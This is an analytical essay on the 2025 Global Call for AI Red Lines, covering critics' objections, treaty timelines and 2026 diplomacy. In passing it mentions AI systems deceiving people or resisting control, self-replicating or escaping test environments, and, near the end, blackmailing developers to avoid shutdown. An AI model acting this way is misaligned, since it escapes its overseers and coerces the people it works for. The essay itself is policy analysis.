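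- Anthropic reported that Opus 4.6 had "saturated most of our automated evaluations" of autonomy, meaning that it scored too high for the tests to rule out dangerous levels.

One reader disputed the claim about chemical weapons. He argued that terrorists need controlled ingredients, expensive equipment and practical skill that no chatbot can give them, and pointed to the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo, which spent about $30 million on a plant that leaked on its own technicians. Manheim thought the equipment would cost tens of thousands of dollars at most. The Global Call expresses concern about the growing autonomy of AI, but none of its examples forbids that autonomy. Outgrowing a test does not mean that a model has copied itself across the internet.

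Still, a red line isn't much use if nobody can check whether it has been crossed, and another reader gave an example of what companies do when they run out of tests. Anthropic asked sixteen of its staff whether Opus 4.6 could be made to replace an entry-level researcher within three months. Eleven said this was unlikely, and five said it was likely or already possible. The company went back to those five to clarify their views, but apparently not to the eleven, and then reported that none of the sixteen thought the model could do this. It relied mainly on this survey to decide that the model had not reached the next threshold for AI research.

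In the discussion under *Smokey, This is not 'Nam*, Manheim said he liked red lines "if, and only if, they have force behind them". He told an old joke about a reservoir that is running dry, whose managers move the "Do Not Drink Below This Line" sign five feet down. He argued that each line people draw and then ignore weakens the next. He feared that if dozens of people died in a chemical attack planned with AI, the public would dismiss it as one more crossed line.

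The German writer Karl von Wendt defended drawing lines anyway, pointing out that people commit murder and nobody concludes that criminal law is unnecessary. About three and a half years earlier, in *Where are the red lines for AI?*, he had asked what a global law against dangerous AI should say. He wanted rules on what developers may decide, such as how much computation to use and which safety tests to run, rather than the alarms Manheim had in mind. But he agreed that too many ignored lines would make people numb.

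The organizers don't appear to have answered Manheim, though they would accept much of what he said. In a research agenda published a few months before his post, CeSIA warned that vague company rules make it easy to "move the goalposts" for the next, more powerful model. The organizers demand enforcement in the appeal, and in the FAQ they imagine national regulators that issue licenses, conduct audits and impose severe penalties, plus an international body modeled on the nuclear inspectorate.

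At the launch, a reader of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* post had also raised a version of the objection. The reader complained that the organizers cited the Biological Weapons Convention as a success, though the treaty had no means of verification and the Soviet Union expanded its secret weapons program right after signing. The organizers replied that they knew this and had asked for verification for that reason, and that they would see about adding a caveat. The FAQ still presents the convention as proof that rivals can cooperate, but it now adds that the later Chemical Weapons Convention "went further", with a verification body that has overseen the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared stockpiles.

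The remaining dispute is about order. The organizers want states to agree on red lines first and then build the means to enforce them, and they can reasonably argue that inspectors need to know what to look for. Manheim thought governments should first become able to monitor AI systems and shut them down, whether or not they had agreed when to do so. His approach has the advantage that this ability would still be useful if the lines turned out to be wrong.

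In August 2026, OpenAI paused part of its work after a model approached the company's own threshold for cyberattacks. This is some evidence against Manheim's bleakest claim, since the threshold did change what the company did. But OpenAI also decided for itself when its safeguards were good enough, so it kept control of the limit. Of all the objections to the Global Call, Manheim's has had the least satisfactory answer, because only governments can answer it.

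### PauseAI, ControlAI and MIRI

PauseAI, MIRI and ControlAI, the three best-known organizations that want a pause or a ban, don't seem to have published any criticism of the Global Call. PauseAI signed it, and doesn't discuss red lines in its FAQ. MIRI and ControlAI, a nonprofit that campaigns against superintelligence, are not on the list of signatory organizations. They may have disapproved of the call, been indifferent to it or missed an email about it. The closest to a published objection is MIRI's early advice against taking smaller steps first, which was about policy in general.

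Their own proposals do imply that a red line takes effect too late. PauseAI argues that nobody knows how long it will take to build superintelligence, and that people often grossly underestimate the pace. It cites a forecast that AI would pass the SAT, the American college entrance exam, in 2055, although a system did so in April 2023. It concludes that "we should act as if we have very little time left". MIRI's researchers believed that their treaty would be enough if states adopted it at once, but warned that progress in AI could make it less effective. From this point of view, a threshold that applies only once a dangerous ability has appeared looks reckless. CeSIA agreed that a useful red line must come before the point of no return, but it also thought people might not notice that point, so it can't be confident of drawing the line in time. The complaint is strongest against thresholds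 like OpenAI's for self-improvement, and weakest against rules that states could apply today, such as the one on nuclear launches.

### Does a small demand make a large one look extreme?

A moderate proposal might also undermine a stronger one by giving politicians a respectable middle option, so that they can dismiss anything beyond it as fringe. Connor Leahy of Conjecture and his colleague Gabriel Alfour, who signed as "Gabe", made this criticism of responsible scaling policies in an October 2023 forum post. Under these policies, companies promise to add safeguards, or stop, as their models reach set levels of danger.

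Leahy and Gabe reported that Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had used his company's policy to present a moratorium as "the most extreme version of an extreme position". ARC, a research group that promoted such policies, called its version a "pragmatic middle ground" between a moratorium and doing nothing. Leahy and Gabe said people had often told them they were a minority even within AI safety, because so many others publicly endorsed an acceptable way to continue AI development. They believed many of these people privately wanted all progress toward human-level AI to stop, and they called the public endorsements lying. They also argued that campaigners who complained about the Overton window, the range of ideas that the public takes seriously, were themselves setting that range.

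The accusation of lying drew most of the replies. One commenter pointed out that someone who wants a minimum wage of $20 an hour can honestly campaign for $15, as long as they don't hide that they'd prefer $20. Another asked whether most people at the companies and funders held the private belief that Leahy and Gabe attributed to them.

Segerie did fairly well by the minimum-wage standard. When asked, he said that he had left out "extinction" to win signatures, and he agreed that a red line on superintelligence would be the most important one. But he said so in forum comments, which few foreign ministers read. He also did not answer a reader who worried that omitting superintelligence from the examples would make the subject look less serious.

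Nobody seems to have shown that the Global Call made a pause or a ban look extreme. Good evidence would be a minister or an executive citing red lines as a reason to reject something stronger, as Amodei reportedly did with scaling policies. The closest case is a comment on the launch post by a supporter who had known about the project in advance. The supporter thought the offer to discuss the risks together sent a better signal than "ban AGI", which opponents might hear as an order to shut up and listen. Leahy and Gabe complained about this contrast, but the example comes from only one forum user.

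The Statement on Superintelligence drew wide support only a month after the Global Call, which is better evidence against the charge that the Call made a ban look extreme. Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #65* described the Statement's supporters as the broadest group ever to sign an open letter about AI safety. They included Geoffrey Hinton, named in the headline of Bloomberg Government's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025), and many others who had also signed the Call. If the Call did make a ban look extreme, that didn't put them off. This evidence isn't conclusive, because the charge is mainly about officials and the Statement's support came mostly from the public and celebrities. Nor can anyone know how many would have signed the Statement without the Call.

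The influence may even go the other way. Another commenter on the 2023 post mentioned the radical flank effect, in which an extreme demand makes a moderate one look reasonable. By that theory, the Statement would have helped the Global Call, though nobody appears to have measured this either.

Conjecture later signed the Global Call. This didn't require Leahy to change his mind about moderate demands, though he may have. In 2023 he was attacking policies that companies had written for themselves and could present as permission to carry on. The Global Call asked governments to impose prohibitions, and a company could not cite it as proof that its own plans were safe.

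## What did supporters of red lines say against a pause or a ban?

The organizers said very little in public against a pause or a ban. On the campaign's website, they criticize neither demand, and in his forum posts Segerie was more often sympathetic to them than critical. In a discussion about why so few AI safety researchers work on politics, he called a treaty against developing superintelligence "the only reasonable option".

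In *A CERN for AI is a distraction* (2026), Segerie considered a plan for the leading AI companies to pause and merge into one international project, named after CERN, Europe's jointly run physics laboratory. He thought the plan would improve safety and said he would be "happy to back" it if it were credibly on offer. But he didn't expect such an offer, because he thought the companies' chief executives had too much ego.

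No prominent signatory seems to have argued against a pause or a ban. The case against these stronger demands has to be assembled from remarks made mostly for other purposes. Segerie and CeSIA made three of the arguments, sometimes only by implication, while defending or refining red lines. A reader of the launch post made another, and a lawyer who wants a ban to work made the most careful legal criticism. The organizers may have been blunter in private or in the French press.

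MIRI, PauseAI, ControlAI and the Future of Life Institute also do not appear to have answered these arguments directly. Most of the replies come from their general proposals or from forum users who share their view.

### Is superintelligence too blurry to ban?

Segerie told Habryka that superintelligence has no clear threshold either. If it arrives gradually, he argued, nothing will trigger a ban on it, so governments need red lines at earlier stages anyway.

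Segerie had held this view for some time. In an older forum debate, he discussed AI systems that could copy themselves across the internet and adapt to survive there. He wrote that "we need a red line before AI becomes human-level", and he thought this kind of replication was one of the last places to draw that line before progress sped up.

Segerie also thought that if such a system escaped before a pause began, it might keep developing while the companies were paused, helped by programmers who make open models smaller and easier to run. His opponent in the debate thought this unlikely, since the system would have to evade constant attempts to shut it down and keep up with the leading companies on far less computing power. Segerie admitted that he didn't know how fast an escaped system would evolve. His argument supports an earlier pause, which most campaigners for a pause would welcome.

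Blurriness is about as much of a problem for red lines on behavior. Self-copying is one of the clearest examples on the organizers' list, yet people already disagree about whether AI has done it. A reader of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* launch post cited a paper whose title said that frontier systems had "surpassed the self-replicating red line". Segerie replied that the paper showed self-copying was possible in principle, but current systems couldn't do it at full scale on the internet. Somebody would therefore have to decide whether the red line covers copying in a laboratory or only copying that people can't stop.

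Earlier lines do have the advantage that mistakes about them are easier to correct. Regulators can probably still act if they notice a year late that a model can copy itself, but they may not be able to if they notice a year late that a company has built superintelligence.

People who drafted bans had already accepted that they also needed lines that developers would reach sooner. Almost two years before the Global Call, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) proposed that states ban human-level AI and everything beyond it, and enforce the ban with limits on computation. It described its first limits as imperfect and said they would have to be lowered as algorithms improved. PauseAI and MIRI also chose limits that inspectors can count. They and Segerie agree that prohibiting superintelligence isn't enough by itself, so they differ mainly over what the earlier lines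 should measure.

### Defining a ban by its outcome

Katalina Hernandez, who trained as a lawyer and does legal research for AI safety projects, published *The Problem with Defining an “AGI Ban” by Outcome* (2025) in the month the call launched. It criticizes proposals to ban artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do most of the intellectual work people do. Hernandez supports banning dangerous development, but she objects that campaigners often define what they want to ban as any AI that could lead to human extinction.

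She argued that such a law would be useless because it could take effect only after the harm, and "extinction leaves no survivors to enforce it". This overstates the problem. Police can stop a dangerous driver before a crash, and a ban on AI that *could* cause extinction might work the same way.

The harder problem is proving how dangerous superintelligence is. PauseAI has collected AI safety researchers' estimates of how likely it is to turn out very badly, which range from 2% to 97%. A judge applying the ban would have to settle that disagreement first, while the company's experts argued for the low end. Segerie's suggested red line against releasing any model with a non-trivial chance of killing everyone has the same weakness, even if a panel of experts decides instead of a judge.

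Hernandez wanted the law to name the precursors that make a catastrophe possible. It should attach strict liability to them, so that a company is responsible for doing the forbidden thing whether or not it meant any harm. She took her examples from existing law:

- European regulators can fine a company for poor data security even if nobody has deliberately broken in.
- In the EU, a manufacturer is liable for a defective product however careful it was.
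- In the United States, supplying restricted software without an export licence is an offence whatever the supplier intended.

Hernandez was partly answering *What could a policy banning AGI look like?* (tsvibt, 2024), which asked whether a fuzzy definition of AGI is really a problem when the legal system uses fuzzy definitions all the time. She replied that society can survive a court's mistake about whether a killing was murder or manslaughter. The threat of prison also discourages people from getting close to that line.

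Hernandez expected a ban on AGI to look more like the EU's AI Act. The Act bans companies from selling or using certain systems, such as those for social scoring, but not from building them, and it usually punishes violations with a fine afterwards. Large companies would treat the fines as a business cost and have their lawyers look for loopholes. She compared this to multinationals that legally avoid perhaps 80% of the tax a law was meant to collect. A ban on AGI would fail if companies avoided it to that extent.

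Her model was nuclear arms control, which uses thresholds such as 8 kg of plutonium, 25 kg of highly enriched uranium, and missiles that can carry 500 kg for 300 km. She suggested, only as illustrations, that the equivalents for AI might be the ability to replicate autonomously, acquire resources at scale or deceive systematically.

The nuclear comparison is less simple than she made it, because nuclear law combines a broad prohibition with quantities that inspectors can measure. The Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids most countries to make nuclear weapons but does not define them. The amounts of plutonium and uranium are the International Atomic Energy Agency's estimates of how much a bomb requires, and inspectors use them to plan their checks. The missile figures come from a voluntary arrangement on exports.

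MIRI's treaty also combines a prohibition of superintelligence with training limits set in FLOP. MIRI modeled the prohibition, Article I, on Article I of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The version on the book's website, *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, has a clause that addresses Hernandez's problem. Any AI development that breaks the limits without the treaty agency's permission "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence". The agency would have to show how much computation a company had used, but not what the company hoped to build or whether the result could kill anyone. This is close to the strict liability that Hernandez wanted.

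A reader of Hernandez's post pointed out that most proposals for a ban already set limits on training or chips. Hernandez conceded that her claim had probably been too broad. She had been thinking of campaigners who, when an official asks for details, only repeat that they want to ban anything that leads to extinction. She thought a limit on chips was at least workable, though companies could get around it, and she praised some PauseAI advocates for saying clearly where they would stop.

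By her standard, PauseAI's proposal is better law than the Global Call, which, as she noted, doesn't "actually propose concrete red lines". The capabilities she listed are red lines on behavior, and inspectors can't yet measure deception the way they can weigh plutonium. Her reasoning is a good objection to the Statement on Superintelligence, if read as a draft law, and also to red lines that nobody has defined.

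Some of her readers doubted that precision would solve the problem. One recalled the American ban on assault weapons, which listed particular features and limited magazine capacity. That reader thought the law precisely defined the wrong things, because much of the list was about how military a gun looked, while more powerful hunting rifles stayed legal.

Another reader, who works in Tokyo, said that Japan's tax authority keeps some of its lines ambiguous and punishes companies that exploit loopholes in bad faith, even if they follow the letter of the law. A strong AI regulator could do the same. Hernandez worried that companies would move their most dangerous projects abroad, and the reader answered that this is true of any global treaty. Vague rules may work if the enforcer is powerful and trusted, but rival states would be slow to give an international body that much discretion.

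### Can a ban come too early?

CeSIA raised the second argument in a footnote to its November 2025 research agenda. In 2019, OpenAI was worried enough about GPT-2, an early language model, to hold back the full version for some months. CeSIA thought that, given the evidence at the time, it was "very reasonable" to be cautious about its successor, GPT-3, too. But it thought a ban on models at that level would probably have been an error, and it didn't want to "cry wolf too soon".

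CeSIA was warning about its own approach, since in the main text of the agenda it recommended concentrating on red lines that address severe international risks. Still, the warning applies more strongly to a broad pause, which stops many systems at once. The example also shows how little hindsight helps, since a sensible person in 2019 could have supported the mistaken ban.

PauseAI concedes in its FAQ that current AI models are not an existential threat and that most of the next ones probably won't be either. The pause would therefore stop some harmless models. A PauseAI campaigner who replied to Hernandez accepted that the limits might be far too strict if superintelligence needed a hundred times the scale, or too loose if better methods let people train it on a desktop computer. The campaigner preferred to err on the side of caution because limits that were too loose could mean extinction.

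The FAQ makes the same point by asking readers whether they would board an aircraft that its engineers gave a 14% chance of crashing. The 14% is the average answer AI researchers gave when asked how likely a very bad outcome was. A fairly small number of very worried researchers pulled that average above the median of 5%, though few people would board an aircraft with a 5% chance of crashing either.

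Comparing the two mistakes is a reasonable answer to the objection that a needless ban would do harm, but it doesn't address the risk that a false alarm can make people less likely to believe the next warning. PauseAI's 2024 proposal would have stopped the training of models stronger than GPT-4. Companies have since trained many such models without causing the catastrophe that PauseAI fears. PauseAI never claimed that all of them would be dangerous, but many people who heard the word "pause" won't remember that.

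Waiting for clear evidence of danger is also risky, because governments might get it only when they can no longer enforce a ban. An essay in Persuasion in favor of prohibiting superintelligence argues that governments can monitor its development now because it takes such a large industrial effort, but that better algorithms and smaller, more efficient chips could make monitoring impossible within a few years.

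A reader of Hernandez's post suggested starting with a definition that is deliberately too broad and narrowing it as people learn more. The reader expected the industry's lobby to grow stronger over time, making a later ban harder to pass, but acknowledged that precise rules based on mature knowledge are generally more likely to pass.

In a 2023 online debate about pausing AI, people who preferred a later, conditional halt argued that waiting would give safety researchers more powerful models to study, and that more people would support a halt once the danger was easier to see. They also argued that companies would accept a later halt more easily because they wouldn't have to give up anything they were already doing. These are real advantages, but they depend on governments being able to impose a halt quickly, and international treaties often take years to negotiate.

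By 2026 Segerie was closer to the campaigners on timing. He wrote on his forum page, *Charbel-Raphael's Shortform*, that a "warning shot", an accident alarming enough to change policy, has no effect unless someone turns it into regulation. When he urged Anthropic to pause, he argued that pausing would only get harder.

### Does demanding a ban close the conversation?

The third argument came from the reader of the launch post who compared red lines favorably with the slogan "ban AGI". The reader thought that red lines offer "customization" because participants get to discuss where the lines should go, which shows that their autonomy is valued. "People do change their mind, if you let them speak theirs first", the reader wrote. The reader also worried that a mass movement for AI safety might be hard to control, and preferred an appeal aimed at prominent people.

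This is plausible advice about diplomats, who will defend a text more readily if they helped write it. But the reader gave no example of an official who refused to discuss a ban, and admitted that knowing about the project beforehand may have biased their view.

A ban also leaves a lot to discuss. MIRI's draft treaty would let states change its list of dangerous activities while it was in force, and the 2023 proposal for a compute cap has an article on revising its thresholds. The Statement on Superintelligence calls for "strong public buy-in" before the prohibition is lifted, which gives the public a say that the Global Call doesn't mention. Red lines sound more open to discussion mainly because nobody has defined them yet. Once states had agreed on a red line, it would hold under any circumstances.

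tsvibt thought that a clearer proposal for a ban might even bring people into the conversation. Supporters would have something concrete to rally around. Researchers who felt trapped in a race could coordinate on a way out of it, and those who wanted to work on other kinds of AI could see that the ban left them alone, so they might oppose it less. tsvibt put a "maybe" in front of each of these, and they remain guesses.

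In his criticism of the CERN idea, Segerie granted that "Let's build together!" is a more attractive pitch than "we need to ban". But he advised people who want to reduce the risks of AI to be direct: "say it, and don't play 4D chess".

He also said the organizers' last big hesitation over the Global Call was whether to ask explicitly for an international agency modeled on the nuclear inspectorate. They left it out mostly to win more support, because the idea sounded "technocratic and wonky" to non-specialists, whereas red lines are intuitive. He now considered such an agency essential, because states were unlikely to respect the lines without independent checks. The organizers openly asked for enforcement, but they chose wording that would appeal to more people, much as the reader had recommended.

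### Would states accept a ban?

The organizers relied most on the fourth argument, political feasibility. "We want to work with political realities", Segerie told Habryka. He presented red lines as the policy most acceptable to states, which implies that a ban is less acceptable, though he seldom said so. Hernandez said explicitly that states were unlikely to agree to halt all frontier development, citing America's AI Action Plan and Europe's "pro-innovation" stance. She thought governments would dismiss a ban unless it was precise enough to block the most dangerous systems and let beneficial work continue.

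Segerie instead proposed agreeing on red lines first and building the institution afterwards. He pointed out that the EU passed its AI Act before anyone had defined every technical threshold. He also cited the protection of the ozone layer, for which countries signed a general convention in 1985 and specific controls in 1987, then gradually strengthened the controls with expert advice. Supporters of a ban could use the ozone example too, because those controls eventually phased out whole classes of chemicals.

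MIRI's side answers with the example of nuclear weapons. *Wouldn't some nations reject a ban?*, a page on the website of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, argues that the world has managed these weapons fairly well for eighty years, although many experts had predicted a large-scale nuclear war. It cites the American strike on Iran's nuclear program in June 2025 as a precedent for enforcement.

That precedent is weak evidence that powerful states would restrain themselves, which a ban on superintelligence would require. The Non-Proliferation Treaty let five countries keep the weapons they had, and the strike on Iran was a powerful state acting against a weaker one. A ban on superintelligence would require the United States and China to give up something their own companies are trying to build. In *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, MIRI's Aaron Scher argues that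 they might, because a misaligned superintelligence would kill its builders along with everyone else, which makes building one self-destructive in a way that other weapons programs need not be. He says countries have done similar things before, but he does not claim that a treaty would be easy.

Scher's argument that superintelligence would be suicide persuades only leaders who believe the warning. A country that expects to control its superintelligence will see it as a decisive advantage.

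PauseAI is more hopeful about China. It notes that the Chinese government regulates AI strictly and has more to fear from a technology it can't control, because it is more controlling than most governments. PauseAI also says that China was the only country to mention a possible pause at one UN Security Council meeting on AI. That is far from accepting inspectors, but it is evidence against the assumption that China would never discuss a pause. PauseAI also argues that AGI is not inevitable, because building it takes very highly paid engineers and the most complex hardware supply chain in the world. Governments could therefore stop it if they wanted to, but they may not want to.

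Campaigners for a ban can also reply that campaigning changes what is politically possible. tsvibt suggested preparing a policy before it had support, so that it would be ready if support came, and thought a clear proposal might help create that support. Hernandez called talk of an AGI ban "rhetoric" until somebody does the legal work, but thought it was useful because it widens the range of policies that politicians will consider and mobilizes groups such as PauseAI and ControlAI. Segerie accepted a version of this argument in 2026, when he argued that a short pause by Anthropic would build political will that published standards could not.

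One of Hernandez's readers wanted to go straight to the leaders of the United States and China. The reader thought that if those leaders viscerally believed superintelligence would kill them and their children, they would forbid every known way of building it and any new one. Hernandez replied that this was how a ban would fail. People who worked on the EU's code of practice for AI companies had told her that successive drafts grew weaker after comments from the companies expected to sign it, even though the code was voluntary. The companies' lawyers would have far more reason to weaken a binding ban, and the same reason to weaken a binding red line.

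## Was an agreement by the end of 2026 achievable?

Governments almost certainly could not have reached the agreement the Global Call describes, with working red lines and robust enforcement, in the fifteen months the organizers allowed. The organizers' plan for the end of 2026 was far more modest, and a group of willing governments could probably have carried it out, but no group appears to have done so by early December. Governments were talking about dangerous AI much more than a year earlier, and some had signed joint statements about it, but they had not agreed to prohibit anything new.

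### Why 2026

The organizers based the deadline on how AI was developing. On the website of the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, they argue that waiting would leave governments less room to act, "both technically and politically", while cross-border harm became more likely. They point to experiments in which AI systems deceived people or resisted control, and to fast progress in coding, which could speed up AI research itself. They also cite a 2024 evaluation by Google DeepMind, in which experts forecast when AI would be able to copy itself and spread across the internet unaided. The experts thought AI might gain this ability as early as late 2025, and their median forecast was 2027.

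If those experts were right, a treaty signed in 2030 might prohibit something that had been going on for years. That is a good reason to want an agreement soon, but it isn't evidence about whether governments could reach one that quickly. The organizers seem to have studied feasibility mostly after the launch. In November 2025 CeSIA was still asking how fast states could negotiate red lines, which kind of agreement to aim for, and what to do if the plan failed. It thought that fast agreements had time pressure in common, and it had found that some went from credible threat to global treaty in under two and a half years, whereas the Global Call allowed half that time.

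Even a missed deadline can be useful, because it gives officials a reason to put a subject on this year's agenda instead of next year's. The organizers may have seen theirs partly this way, though they did not say so.

### Two finish lines

The organizers proposed working toward the deadline at the India summit in February 2026 and the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July. Countries in the G7's Hiroshima process, which had produced voluntary guidance for AI developers, might promote the idea of red lines first. In India, governments could turn the companies' Seoul pledges into shared thresholds, then write these into national regulation and public purchasing rules. The Geneva meeting would produce an outcome document with clear, verifiable red lines.

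The organizers offered two options for the end of 2026. Either "a UN General Assembly resolution could be initiated" to welcome the red lines and invite negotiations, or ministers from willing states could launch treaty talks in a joint statement.

Both fall well short of the appeal that Nobel laureates signed, which urges governments to have red lines in operation, with robust enforcement, by the end of 2026. Under the FAQ's plan, treaty talks would begin around then. "Initiated" is especially weak, since it could literally describe a draft resolution that one ambassador had circulated and nobody had voted on. Someone who read only the appeal's four paragraphs would not have guessed that this would satisfy the people who wrote it.

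The stages also depended on one another. The Geneva meeting was supposed to build on the red lines endorsed in India, and the Assembly was supposed to welcome the ones defined in Geneva. If the meeting in India produced nothing, diplomats would have more to do at each later meeting and less time to do it.

### How long other treaties took

To show that red lines are possible, the organizers list eight treaties and declarations on their website, with the year of each but not how long it took. The table gives the time taken for the four most relevant to AI. The starting points are somewhat arbitrary, because scientists had warned about the ozone layer since 1974 and campaigners had organized against landmines since 1992.

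| Agreement | First formal step | Opened for signature | Time taken | Further wait until in force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Non-Proliferation Treaty | Irish resolution at the UN, December 1961 | July 1968 | 6 years 7 months | 1 year 8 months |
| Biological Weapons Convention | British proposal, August 1968 | April 1972 | 3 years 8 months | 2 years 11 months |
| Montreal Protocol | Vienna Convention, March 1985 | September 1987 | 2 years 6 months | 1 year 3 months |
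| Mine Ban Treaty | Canadian invitation, October 1996 | December 1997 | 1 year 2 months | 1 year 5 months or less |
| Global Call's deadline | Appeal, September 2025 | End of 2026 | 1 year 3 months | None allowed |

Among the precedents, only the Mine Ban Treaty was agreed quickly enough to fit the Global Call's timetable. In October 1996 Canada's foreign minister, Lloyd Axworthy, surprised delegates at a conference in Ottawa by inviting them to return and sign a ban before the end of 1997, and 122 states did. But a government had set that deadline and was prepared to host the signing, and it was already clear what counted as a landmine. The treaty also has no inspectorate and relies mostly on members to report on themselves, so it would not have met the Global Call's demand for robust enforcement.

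The United States, Russia and China never joined the Mine Ban Treaty. The organizers find this encouraging because it shows that smaller countries can make binding law without the largest military powers. That works fairly well for landmines, since a country that clears its own fields protects its farmers whatever Russia does. A ban on self-copying AI would protect its members much less if it didn't cover American and Chinese companies. Members would have some leverage, because they could keep forbidden products out of their markets, and the Netherlands is home to ASML, the only company that makes the machines needed for the most advanced chips. But they would also be under pressure to leave. In 2025, Finland, Poland and the three Baltic states decided to quit the Mine Ban Treaty because they feared Russia, which was not bound by it.

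The Montreal Protocol is the best precedent for the organizers. It took only two and a half years, it included the main producers of the chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and its members agreed to restrict trade in those chemicals with countries that stayed out. But states had already signed a general convention on the ozone layer before those two and a half years began. The chemicals were also a small part of their makers' business, and the makers expected to sell substitutes, whereas AI is the whole business of OpenAI and Anthropic.

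The other two treaties are less helpful. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took more than six years even though both superpowers wanted it and neither had to give up any warheads. The Biological Weapons Convention was quicker partly because it left out verification, the weakness that a reader had raised at the launch. States later spent years negotiating over how to add inspections, and the United States rejected the result in 2001.

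The organizers also cite the 2005 UN Declaration on Human Cloning as a text that set "a crucial global norm". In 2001 France and Germany proposed a binding treaty against cloning babies. Almost every country opposed the practice, but the United States and others insisted on banning the cloning of embryos for research as well. After more than three years of deadlock, the General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration by 84 votes to 34, with 37 abstentions. The demand for a wider ban was a large part of the reason that near-universal agreement on the narrow one did not produce a treaty.

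### The Security Council in September 2025

The organizers got their first diplomatic hearing on 24 September 2025, two days after the launch, when the Security Council held an open debate on AI chaired by South Korea's president, Lee Jae Myung. According to the United Nations' summary of the meeting, *Innovation Must Serve Humanity*, Bengio told the Council that AI could surpass people at most cognitive tasks within five to ten years, and that scientists still didn't know how to design systems that would not harm anyone. Panama's foreign minister called urgently for an international framework to regulate the development and deployment of AI. Sierra Leone's foreign minister wanted a framework to limit the power of a few countries and companies over everyone else.

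Segerie was delighted, and wrote that the principle of red lines had never "been discussed so openly and at such a high diplomatic level." But his count of supporters combined governments that favored red lines with those that favored regulation of any kind, and the UN's summary contains much more support for regulation in general than for red lines.

The American delegate, presidential science adviser Michael Kratsios, said, "We totally reject all efforts by international bodies to assert centralized control" (Klare, *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*, 2025). He also listed "so-called 'existential risks'" among the ideological fixations he considered dangers to progress. This was worse for the organizers than his objection to the UN, because they had argued that even rivals would cooperate out of fear of the same disasters. The United States, one of the two countries they most needed,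 was denying that those disasters were worth fearing.

The General Assembly met on AI the next day and agreed to hold further sessions of the Global Dialogue in 2026 and 2027. Guterres announced a scientific panel of 40 members. The organizers hoped to use these bodies, but the Dialogue had a session scheduled for 2027, so it was not designed to finish anything in 2026. The Stimson Center, a Washington think tank, found the Council's debate ironic because the technology was changing faster than diplomats could reach consensus.

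### New Delhi and Geneva

More than 80 countries sent delegations to the summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Their final declaration has seven "chakras", or pillars, one of which is safe and trustworthy AI. CeSIA's newsletter *Sept chakras et zéro contrainte pour l'IA* ("Seven chakras and zero constraint for AI") reports that each pillar includes a reminder that its initiatives are voluntary and not legally binding. CeSIA counted the word "voluntary" fifteen times. The governments did not endorse the initial set of red lines that the Call's organizers had hoped for.

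They also did not turn the companies' pledges into shared thresholds. In the same weeks, Anthropic abandoned its promise never to train or release a new model without sufficient safety measures, which weakened one of the voluntary commitments the organizers wanted to build on. The heads of the leading companies did speak in favor of international rules. Sam Altman thought the world might need something like the nuclear inspectorate, Demis Hassabis wanted minimum shared standards, and Dario Amodei said "I think it's possible" of a verified global treaty that included China.

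CeSIA partly blamed the United States, because Kratsios had again rejected global governance of AI, but it added that an American veto doesn't stop other countries from moving ahead. This makes the result harder to excuse, since the other governments in New Delhi could have announced a joint red line separately, and none seems to have done so.

The second chance for an agreement was supposed to come in Geneva in the week of 6 to 10 July, when the first full Global Dialogue shared a conference center with two other UN events. *Semaine de la gouvernance de l'IA à Genève* (2026), an Inter-Parliamentary Union briefing for national parliaments, describes that week as the largest concentration of international activity on AI governance so far. There is no sign that the Dialogue produced the document defining verifiable red lines that the organizers had planned for.

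CeSIA analyzed the 1,534 written submissions to the Dialogue, which came from governments, companies, universities and civil society groups. It found that 73% mentioned safety and that more favored binding instruments than voluntary ones, even among those from industry. This is better evidence of demand than a list of signatories, because respondents wrote about policy in their own words. But the figures give a university's submission the same weight as a government's, although only governments can sign a treaty.

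Governments were also starting to build separate institutions. In July China founded the World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and 29 countries joined, including Russia, Brazil and Indonesia. It might eventually set international standards for AI development, though the United States probably wouldn't follow them. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (2026) discusses this split.

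### Trump and Xi

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had made some progress on their own. Trump visited Xi in Beijing on 14 and 15 May 2026, and afterwards the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the two "AI superpowers" would start talking. They were willing to discuss common guardrails, especially ways to keep the most powerful models out of the wrong hands.

Another newsletter, *Téléphone rouge*, which CeSIA publishes from the organizers' side, attributes this change to the models' new hacking skills. Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had found thousands of unknown security flaws in common operating systems and browsers. Anthropic gave only about twenty companies access to the model, and several governments were alarmed. OpenAI released a comparable model about two weeks later. Trump's government had shelved the talks with China that began under Joe Biden, but now it had a reason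 to resume them.

CeSIA compared an emergency channel to the hotline between Washington and Moscow. The hotline carried its first message in August 1963, ten months after the Cuban missile crisis, which shows that frightened rivals can act fast. But it cost almost nothing, and neither side had to give up a weapon to install it. CeSIA acknowledged that diplomacy moves over decades, a pace suited to nuclear arsenals, while AI advances in months.

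By October the two countries had reached a narrow deal on AI incidents, according to *From the General Assembly to the Security Council* (2026), a commentary from New York University's Center on International Cooperation. This was the first sign since Lima that both would accept a joint commitment on AI. But such a deal mainly covers what to do after something has gone wrong, while a red line is meant to prevent it.

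### September 2026

The busiest month came a year after the launch. Stanciuc reports that on 7 September Volker Türk, the UN's human rights chief, called for international red lines. "The need for AI governance is widely acknowledged, but where is the action?" he asked. He addressed the countries where companies develop AI and those in its supply chain, which could include small but important states such as the Netherlands.

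Türk also came closer to defining a red line than the organizers had in their appeal. He said that AI which escapes its testing environment, or blackmails its developers to avoid being switched off, "is AI that is too powerful". Developers had already seen both behaviors, the first in OpenAI's models that July and the second in safety tests, so by his standard companies had already built AI that was too powerful. But his office can't bind any government.

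Two weeks later, leaders from 21 countries and the European Commission published the *Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*. They wanted testing to be mandatory, companies to give qualified outsiders enough access to assess the risks, and governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also invited UN members to consider an institution that would set standards, verify compliance, and bring states together when AI crossed agreed thresholds. Of everything governments signed that year, the Call comes closest to the organizers' plan, because red lines would need verification and shared thresholds.

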